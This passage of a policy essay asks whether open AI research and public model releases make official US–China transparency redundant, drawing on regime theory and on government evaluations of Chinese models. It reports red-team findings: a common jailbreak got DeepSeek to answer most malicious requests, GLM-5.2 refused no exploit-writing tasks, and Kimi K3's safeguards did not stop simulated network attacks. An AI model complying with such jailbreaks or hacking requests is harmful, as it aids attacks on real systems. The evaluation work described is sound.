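# Do Open AI Research and Public Model Releases Make Official Transparency Between States Redundant?

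## How states learn what a rival's AI can do

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) learn about each other's systems in two ways. Much of what they know is public information, meaning anything an outsider can find out about a developer without help from that developer's government, such as research papers, released models, test scores, company statements, leaks and satellite images of data centres. They can also set up institutional transparency, in which states share information through an agreed channel, such as declarations, inspections, joint tests, incident notices or regular talks. Public information about AI is plentiful for a technology with military uses, and some people conclude that official channels would be redundant. The argument mainly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems.

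### Basic terms

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers step by step until the model does well on its training tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, so a developer with few chips can match the training compute of a rival with more chips by running its own for longer.

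The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, test and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers but lets outsiders use the model, so they can ask it questions and study the answers but cannot inspect the parameters. The public has no access to an unreleased model, though the company's staff may already be using it.

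A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. In late 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores from the Intelligence Index, a ranking that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the public models with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Some of that gap comes from the choice of benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests.

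Index scores mean little to policymakers, so analysts often convert them into a capability lag, the number of months since the leading country's models first reached the level of the rival's current best model. For example, Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Why a government wants to know

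The most obvious reason states want to know what a rival's AI can do is fear of falling behind. An AI system that is good at breaking into computer networks helps the state that has it and threatens the others. A government that does not know how close its rival is to building one has reason to hurry, which gives the rival reason to hurry too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe.

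In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because past that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. If he is right, misjudging the American lead by a few months means misjudging how far the United States can safely slow by the same amount.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough. Nobody gave her a clear answer. Evaluations had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet she kept hearing that China was catching up or might win. Behind this view she found a worry that the benchmarks miss something, or that China has a secret advantage that will soon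 show. She concludes that the problem is more about psychology than capabilities. Her evidence comes from conversations and public commentary, so it cannot establish how widespread the worry is. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that better scores alone would calm a race, because scores cover only the models that have been tested, and the fear is about what hasn't been.

Governments also want to know whether a rival's developers test dangerous models before using them, whether there has been an accident, and whether the rival is keeping a promise. Suppose two states are considering an agreement not to train any model above a certain amount of compute. Both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would gain from cheating while the other complied. If neither can detect a breach, each must consider that it may be the only one complying. Cautious leaders will then refuse to sign, or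 sign and cheat a little as a hedge, and an agreement that both sides wanted will fail.

### Keohane on institutions and information

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, built a general theory around failures of this kind in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and, at greater length, in *After Hegemony* (1984). He wanted to explain why self-interested states create international regimes when there is no world government above them. A regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in some area. His cases came mostly from trade, money and oil, and his standard example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed much of world trade after 1945.

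He starts by separating cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's selfish policy already serves the others' goals, so no one needs to communicate. In cooperation, governments adjust policies that would otherwise clash. By his definition, rivals can therefore cooperate, and cooperation arises only where there is real or potential conflict.

The core of the theory comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that under certain conditions private bargaining can solve problems that seem to call for a government. Keohane illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot settles on the washing of a nearby laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has every legal right to pollute, the laundry could offer it $15,000, for example, to clean up, which would leave each of them $5,000 better off. The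 bargain needs no regulator, but it does require a clear legal framework that settles who is liable for what, perfect information, and no bargaining costs.

Keohane observes that world politics meets none of these three conditions. If it met all of them, he writes, one-off agreements would cost nothing and regimes would be unnecessary, so regimes must be valuable because they make up for at least one missing condition. If public information about AI were close to perfect, it would remove only one of the three reasons for building institutions. A government that knows everything about its rival's models may still need a settled definition of a violation and a place to negotiate.

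Keohane considers the informational reason the most important of the three, and he explains it through the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. The seller knows whether the car is a "lemon", the buyer does not, and both know this. Fearing a swindle, buyers hold back, and honest sellers of good cars cannot make sales that would have benefited both sides. More talk does not solve this problem. Governments face the same obstacle when a partner who knows more than they do proposes a deal.

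Regimes lower this obstacle in several ways. Their rules give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct, and their meetings give officials a place to do so. A secretariat can give all members roughly the same information. Monitoring makes cheating riskier, and links between issues add to the consequences, because a government caught cheating on one issue may suffer for it on others. Officials who deal with their foreign counterparts every month also learn things that formal notes between ministries leave out.

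Keohane argues that governments need to know more than a partner's resources and formal negotiating position. They also need to know how the partner judges the situation internally, how strongly it cares, and whether it would stick to an agreement once circumstances turned against it. In his phrase, they need "to know their partners, not merely know about them". A model's benchmark score is knowledge *about* a rival in this sense. Even if accurate, it may leave open whether the rival means to honour a limit next year.

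Keohane argues that a government that shuts outsiders out of its decision-making will struggle to convince anyone that its commitments are genuine, and that potential partners will give its promises less weight. In a footnote, he recalls that the strategist and economist Thomas Schelling asked in 1960 how the United States could prove to a suspicious Soviet Union that it was not planning a surprise attack. Schelling thought that telling the truth would not be enough without some way to authenticate the facts, which Keohane takes to mean opening oneself to outside monitoring.

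Keohane's theory has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that the parties share some interest in agreeing, and most of his examples involve wealthy market economies on fairly good terms. He concedes that joining a regime is risky, since a state that relies on others' promises suffers if they break them. He also argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to start, partly because a working regime produces the information that makes members willing to stay, which is an advantage that two rivals without a regime lack.

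In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that leaders know things about their own military strength and willingness to fight that other states do not, and have reason to misrepresent them to get a better deal. Talking may therefore fail to clear up who is stronger or more determined, and even rational leaders can miss a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting.

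### The two routes in practice

On 23 July 2026, two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the model with others on ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model given a software weakness can develop a complete, working attack on it. This is the best case for learning about a rival's AI from public releases, because the testers had access to the model, chose the questions themselves and did not rely on what Chinese officials declared. The results cover only the released model at the date of the test.

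The official route is much less developed. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both governments reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model inside its own network, Washington could not learn of it from benchmarks but could learn of it from a message through the channel. The message would also signal that Beijing knew of the accident and wanted the Americans to know, though Washington would have to decide whether to believe it.

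Military diplomacy has faced this problem for longer than AI policy has. *Defense Transparency* (Lindsay, 2011) presents a definition of transparency, developed at a University of California conference, under which a state "credibly" tells others how strong its armed forces are, what they are doing and what it plans to do with them. The information has to be "timely, relevant, and sufficient", so that other states can check it against what the state says it is doing. The state sends this information deliberately, which distinguishes transparency from news reports and from intelligence that rivals collect on their own. "Credibly" means that the signal is costly to fake. "Sufficient" allows technical details of weapons to stay confidential as long as what remains hidden is not enough to cause a gross miscalculation. The definition also describes an ongoing process that includes exchanges and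 conferences as well as reports, because the receiving side has to interpret what it gets.

Lindsay warns that more information does not always help and does not build trust by itself. He cites work by the political scientist Kristin Lord on cases in which information from unauthorised sources undermined diplomacy or deepened misperceptions. Leaks and press reports about AI companies are such sources, and they make up a good part of the public record. Official transparency can also reach a deadlock, as Lindsay saw in relations between Washington and Beijing fifteen years ago. The Americans regularly said they could not trust China without more transparency, and the Chinese replied that they could not be transparent without more trust.

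Building an official channel takes work and political capital, and a government has to give up some secrecy to make it credible. Whether it is worth building depends on how much it would add. The channel would be strictly redundant if governments learned nothing new from it, and redundant in practice if nothing they learned would change a decision. American and British officials can already test Chinese models, read Chinese papers and estimate how many months China lags behind. Declarations, inspections and joint tests would be worthwhile only if they gave officials further information that could change their decisions.

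## The argument that public information is enough

The claim that official channels would be redundant rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can learn what a rival's developers are able to build from papers, released models, benchmark scores and estimates of computing power.
2. They learn it early and fully enough to avoid a dangerous surprise.
3. What a rival's AI can do is what a government needs to know.
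4. An official channel would carry nothing that is not already public.

All four resemble ideas in older writing about satellites, arms control and the causes of war. In 1998 the political scientist Ann Florini published an article called *The End of Secrecy*, and an essay on George Washington University's *Writing* site uses the same phrase to describe a world where anyone with a credit card can buy sharp satellite pictures of secret sites. AI supports the idea better than satellites did, because American and British testers could run Kimi K3 themselves, while Cold War analysts mostly had to judge a Soviet missile from photographs and radio signals.

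The premise about early and full warning is much more demanding. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that anything that makes the world more transparent lowers the risk of war, but it doesn't follow that the information already in public is enough. Dan Lindley (2006) notes in *Promoting Peace with Information* that many victims of surprise attacks had enough warning signs to see them coming but ignored or misread them. He blames secrecy in part, but mostly the blinkers of the people and organisations reading the signs. This is a reason to doubt that public information is enough, but it also weakens the case for official transparency, because officials who overlook public evidence may overlook an official report too, unless the channel also gives them someone to question about it.

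The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Lindley quotes, comes close to accepting the premise that capability is what matters. He argued that most wars end in defeat for at least one country that had expected to win, so anything that helps nations agree on their relative power is a potential cause of peace. On this view, test scores and lag estimates are the right kind of information. Dario Amodei's argument about how far American companies can slow down rests heavily on a lag estimate.

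The argument that an official channel would provide no new information came up in the debate over Open Skies, a treaty that lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Lindley describes the objection that civilian and military satellites were making the flights redundant.

### What "redundant" means

An official report is strictly redundant if a government that has already taken in the public evidence ends up with exactly the same estimate after reading it. Statisticians call this conditional independence. For every possible state of the rival's AI programme,

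P(state | public evidence, report) = P(state | public evidence).

Suppose a Chinese official hands over a table of scores copied from a public leaderboard. An American analyst who has read the leaderboard learns nothing from the table.

A report can repeat public news without being redundant in this sense. Suppose newspapers, citing one anonymous employee, report that a laboratory has lost control of a model, and analysts give the story a 30% chance of being true. If Beijing then confirms it, the analysts will raise their estimate a great deal.

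In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell developed a general way to compare sources of information, which he called experiments. One experiment is at least as informative as another if every decision-maker, whatever the choices and stakes, would do at least as well with its results. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the less informative experiment by adding random noise to the results of the more informative one. By this standard, an official report is strictly redundant if someone with only the public evidence and, if needed, random numbers could have written an equally informative one.

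A report is practically redundant if it changes no decision, even though it may change an estimate. A government that would start a training run whether its rival was four months behind or twelve has no practical use for a more precise figure. By Blackwell's result, a strictly redundant report is useless for every decision, while any other report would be useful for at least one. Anyone who calls a channel practically redundant therefore has to say which decisions they mean.

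The four premises contain two arguments. The first is that an official channel is strictly redundant if it would carry nothing new, however poor the public record is. The second is that the channel is practically redundant, even if it carries something new, when public sources reveal capabilities early and fully and governments need to know only about capabilities. A critic has to show that the channel would add information and that this information is relevant to a decision. Neither argument covers the uses Keohane saw in institutions besides supplying information.

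### A worked example

Suppose Washington will delay a training run by six months only if it is more than 80% sure that China is more than six months behind. Suppose also that public sources put the lag at eight months, with a standard deviation of three months. If the error in that estimate follows a bell curve, there is a 75% chance that the lag exceeds six months, so Washington does not delay.

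An official channel then supplies another estimate, which is equally precise and also comes out at 8 months. The combined estimate is still 8, and the only question is how much the uncertainty shrinks. If each estimate has standard deviation σ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average has standard deviation

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2).

| Evidence | Standard deviation | Chance the lag exceeds 6 months | Washington delays? |
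|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources alone | 3.0 months | 75% | No |
| Plus an official estimate with independent errors | 2.1 months | 83% | Yes |
| Plus an official estimate whose errors correlate at 0.9 | 2.9 months | 75% | No |

Errors are independent when the two estimates go wrong for unrelated reasons. They would correlate strongly if, say, a ministry compiled its estimate from the same leaderboards that American analysts had read. In this example, the official estimate raises Washington's probability above 80% only if the correlation is below about 0.25. Additional estimates help little if their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between each pair, even an unlimited number of estimates of 8 months would leave the standard deviation at about 2.85 months and the probability at 76%.

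Different pieces of public evidence about AI can share the same error. An index score, a government test and a lag estimate may look like three independent sources, but if all three depend on released models and the rival's best model is unreleased, all three will make the rival seem further behind than it is. Inspectors who could see unreleased models would also make mistakes, but for different reasons, so their findings could help check the public evidence unless the host hid the same models from them.

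Washington would have to decide whether to build the channel before knowing what it would report. At that point, the independent estimate has about a 54% chance of taking Washington past 80%, because any figure above about 7.6 months would do it. The correlated estimate would have to be above about 8.9 months, which has about a 25% chance. So even a heavily correlated source has a little value at that stage, because its estimate will sometimes differ from the public one.

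### How much security regimes add where rivals already know a lot

Lindley, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, studied whether security regimes give adversaries much information they don't already have. Security regimes are international institutions through which states cooperate to prevent war. He examined the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after the Napoleonic Wars, and United Nations missions in Cyprus, on the Golan Heights, in Namibia and in Cambodia. In each case he traced particular incidents to find out who learned what and whether it affected what they did, then graded the evidence from weak to strong.

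Lindley separates the information that regimes provide, which he calls cooperative transparency, from what states can learn in other ways. One is ambient transparency, which comes from the mass media, travel, trade and telecommunications, and from the work of non-governmental organisations, think tanks and universities. Another is intelligence, a state's own directed effort to collect information, for example with satellites or spies. Most public information about AI is ambient in this sense, though a government that downloads a rival's model and tests it is doing something closer to intelligence. His main finding on the subject is that regimes add information most easily when both ambient transparency and intelligence are poor.

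The Golan Heights is Lindley's clearest example of a regime that added little. Since 1974 a UN force has monitored a buffer zone between the Israeli and Syrian armies and inspected the areas on either side where their agreement limits troops and weapons. According to the peacekeeping scholar John Mackinlay, whom Lindley cites, the UN force may at first have monitored the area as effectively as the two armies did. The armies then rebuilt their intelligence services while the UN's capabilities stagnated, and they came to treat the UN as little more than a backup. The only period for which Lindley found strong evidence that the force had added information was in 1974, when the armies were separating.

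The missions in Namibia and Cambodia did better, because people there had few reliable sources. Before the UN-run election in Cambodia, a rumour spread that the ballot pencils contained radio beacons that would reveal to satellites how people had voted. The UN countered such rumours with its own radio broadcasts, puppet shows and town meetings. Turnout reached 90% in Cambodia and 96% in Namibia.

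Lindley's grades below show how well the evidence from each mission supports two claims: that the mission gave people information, and that the information calmed unwarranted fears.

| UN mission | Other sources available | Gave information | Calmed unwarranted fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golan Heights | Good | Moderate/weak | Moderate/weak |
| Cyprus | Plentiful but partisan | Moderate/weak | Moderate/weak |
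| Namibia | Poor | Moderate/strong | Moderate/strong |
| Cambodia | Poor | Moderate | Moderate/strong |

In his discussion of Open Skies, Lindley writes that "redundant sources of information make new sources less valuable." He then calls this a bit simplistic, and his cases support that qualification. He graded four missions using his own judgement, and the two successes mostly involved voters who had heard false rumours rather than governments judging each other's armies.

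The Golan is also a poor test of the redundancy argument, because the mission had other handicaps. It gave the details of each inspection only to the side it had inspected, so the other side could learn little from them. Both armies restricted its work, and Lindley (2004), in *UNDOF*, adds that problems from the size of the force to its rigid procedures made it less effective. The mission also had little fear to calm, since neither government wanted trouble there. Syria even reduced its forces on the Golan in 1982, while it was fighting Israel in Lebanon.

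Information was plentiful in Cyprus, but the two sides remained uncertain about each other. The south of the island had many newspapers, almost all slanted towards the Greek Cypriots. When soldiers worked on a fortification near the buffer zone, the other side sometimes couldn't tell whether they were repairing it, which the rules allowed, or strengthening it, which the rules forbade. Each side was so suspicious that the UN's reports might fail to reassure it, whatever their contents. Lindley concludes that official information works best when people are somewhat uncertain, have few competing sources, and are not too suspicious to believe it.

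By these criteria, the United States and China look more like the two sides in Cyprus than the armies on the Golan. Washington is uncertain about what Chinese laboratories have not released, and there are many competing sources of information. Zilan Qian's conversations in Washington also suggest that suspicion can persist despite reassuring test scores. An official channel could provide missing information, but it might struggle to persuade anyone. The comparison is loose, because peacekeeping is a very different job from exchanging information about software.

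South Africa wanted Cuban troops to leave Angola before it gave up control of neighbouring Namibia, and it had the technology to check their withdrawal for itself. But, as the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna explains in a passage that Lindley quotes, an accusation of cheating would have persuaded few people if it came from South Africa alone. Angola and Cuba wanted UN monitors as well, so that South Africa could not back out and blame them. The monitors' reports may have told South African intelligence almost nothing new, but they mattered to anyone else trying to judge who had kept the agreement. An American accusation that a Chinese laboratory had broken a limit on training would face a similar problem with other governments, however good the evidence was.

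### What capability leaves out

A government with complete and timely knowledge of what a rival's AI can do would still have reason to ask about other things. One of Lindley's cases from the Concert of Europe shows how much they can matter. In October 1814 Tsar Alexander of Russia, who supported Prussia's claim to Saxony, boasted that he had 200,000 men in the duchy of Warsaw and dared the other powers to drive them out. On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty to resist Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, told Alexander about it the next day, and Russia then made Prussia back down. Alexander could not have learned that the three governments had agreed to act together by counting their soldiers.

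Lindsay cites Teo Chee Hean, who as Singapore's defence minister in 2009 distinguished information about a state's military capabilities from information about how it plans to use them. A lag estimate covers only capabilities.

Capability figures can also make conflict more likely. Steven Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, summarises Kristin Lord's argument that disclosure cannot settle disputes that reflect real conflicts of interest, and that information about military capabilities may reveal a weakness that tempts a stronger state to attack. Lindley similarly concludes that an accurate estimate of a rival's strength makes a state that wants to overturn the existing order less likely to start a war if it finds that it is weaker, and more likely if it finds that it is stronger. Blainey's hope that agreement about relative power will produce peace therefore depends partly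 on what the stronger side wants.

Defenders of the redundancy argument can reasonably reply that a cautious government might ignore a rival's promises and prepare for what the rival could do. Lindsay himself calls intentions "notoriously hard to measure and subject to change", and Fearon explained why leaders have reason to misrepresent theirs. An official channel that carried mainly assurances about intentions would give such a government little it could use.

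The reply works less well for safeguards and conduct, which are facts about what a developer is doing now. Two Chinese laboratories could release models with identical scores, both eight months behind the American frontier. One might test every model for dangerous abilities before letting staff use it, protect the parameters against theft and report accidents to its government, while the other does none of this. The lag estimate would be the same for both, but a government deciding whether to sign a safety agreement, or how urgently to prepare for an accident, would want to know which laboratory it was dealing with.

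## What released models, papers and test scores reveal

The argument that official transparency is redundant assumes that outsiders can learn what a rival's developers are able to build. Open-weight models are the best evidence for this, because a government can download the weights and study the model for as long as it likes without asking permission. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so Washington can learn more this way than Beijing can.

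### What testers can learn from open weights

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the method. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran the model on cloud servers that CAISI controlled instead of using Z.ai's own service. Z.ai therefore could not see the questions or alter the model during the tests. The testers also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, so it was unlikely that a mistake in their set-up was making the model look weak.

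Testers with the weights can also check how a model responds to attempts at misuse. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. American models responded to 8%. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. Such tests can help distinguish a careful laboratory from a careless one, but they don't show how a company handles its models before release.

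Engineers can read a released model's design from its files, including the number of parameters and their arrangement, and work out how much hardware it needs. They can also train it further on their own data to see what someone else could adapt it to do.

Much of the process that produced a model cannot be reconstructed from its weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages from its training text, but they cannot recover all of it. They also cannot tell how many training runs failed first, what the whole effort cost, or whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model.

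Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, shows that a developer can hold back a stronger version of a model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training because it did not want to publish weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber benchmark, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Outsiders who test the published weights will measure only the weaker version. They know about the stronger one only because Moonshot mentioned it, and nobody outside the company has verified either score. Z.ai also delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Chinese developers keep taking such precautions, open weights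 will reveal less about what they can build in cyber, one of the fields that worry other governments most.

China has a harder time evaluating American models. Its testers can pay to use closed models, but American companies add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI tested the American models with these system-level safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without the companies' cooperation. A Chinese institute that ran the same hacking tests through the public services would probably record lower scores and could underestimate the capabilities available to American developers.

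### What DeepSeek's technical reports disclosed

Papers provide some information that the weights do not. DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, published technical reports with its general-purpose model V3 in December 2024 and with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. In the V3 report, DeepSeek described a network of 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. DeepSeek also reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but it did not list the sources of the text, and its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

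In the R1 report, DeepSeek explained that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correctly solving mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. It also described two approaches that had failed. It did not publish the training data or the code, and within days Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to reconstruct them. The V3 and R1 reports were still unusually informative for the industry. Epoch AI rates its estimates of the two models' training compute as "Confident", while it lists the compute of most closed American models as "Unknown".

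A rival could learn much about DeepSeek's methods from its published documents, and could check some claims by testing the weights or trying to reproduce the methods. But DeepSeek chose which experiments to mention and, for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, which test scores to report. CAISI checked how well those scores represented the model.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, after testing the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. OpenAI developed GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic developed Opus 4.6.

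| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language), held out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (expert-level problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
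| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple choice) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles), held out | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition problems) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 (school competition problems) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 (school competition problems) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
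| All fields | CAISI's overall rating, in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

To combine the results into one rating, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which uses students' answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the models are the students. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

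pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability (θᵢ) equals a task's difficulty (δⱼ) has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises towards 100% as its ability increases. The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

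CAISI puts these abilities on a points scale, on which GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points. It describes every 200 points as tripling the odds of solving a task, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^(460/200)). Tripling is a rounded figure. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which makes them about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

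If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do at most three percentage points better. The school mathematics tests consist largely of tasks that V4 Pro solves about that often, so the two models score almost the same on them.

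CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged by about 8 months because it had about the same ability as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier. The margin of error on V4 Pro's rating was 28 points either way. American models gained 460 points in about 8 months, so 28 points is worth roughly two weeks. That margin does not include the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which turned out to be much larger.

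### Developers' own scores and held-out tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about 2 months earlier. CAISI disagreed, mostly because it used different tests. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, but V4 Pro did much worse on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held out, so developers have not seen the tasks and cannot train their models on them. Answers to public benchmarks circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, and developers have a commercial reason to train for the tests that customers look at. Open weights help keep test questions private, because testers can run the model without sending the questions to the developer's servers. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2,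 but by only 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering.

Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro's largest gap to GPT-5.5, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI lists as a public benchmark. In 2025 Chinese models already did worst on long practical tasks, even public ones. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, it beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark and came within about three points of it on GPQA, but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Chinese developers may have been weaker at building models that work through many steps without help, and DeepSeek may have left out some of the tests that show this weakness.

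CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

There are also good reasons to question CAISI's results. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check the scores because CAISI keeps the tasks private. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

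CAISI answers part of this criticism by stating that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. If that is true, it did not drop a test because a Chinese model did well on it, but it could still have designed a suite that favours American strengths. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight and ran only one test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, and one cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on V4 Pro. Each of those two benchmarks therefore counted for a fifth of the model's result.

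However, CAISI has also published results favorable to a Chinese model. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable. An agency that wanted only to belittle Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish the 2026 finding.

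### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The blogger scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. These figures suggest a model close to the frontier. But the joint assessment published by UK AISI and CAISI on 23 July covered only the model's hacking skills, which were much further behind.

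ExploitBench, one of the two tests, contains 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and a patch that fixes the weakness, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

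| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to attack. The simulated network had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this.

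The evaluation was preliminary. The testers ran only a selection of their usual tests because the weights were not out yet and Moonshot's hosting set-up limited the testing. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone, which gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The published results also omit the names of the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Without those models' names and release dates, a reader cannot convert the gap into months. Scores also vary slightly between test runs. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint results fifteen days later.

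Kimi K3's uneven results may be related to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would explain why the model was strong in general but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and would have left few such answers to copy. The scores would also fit if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking skills. Nobody can read the training data from the released weights, so they can't show which explanation is right.

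UK AISI intended to run its fuller set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public. No results from those tests appear to have come out by early October 2026, and the only cyber scores for the newer K3.1 Pro are Moonshot's own.

### How many months behind?

The best-known estimates of China's lag range from about 2 months to more than 8, partly because they measure different things.

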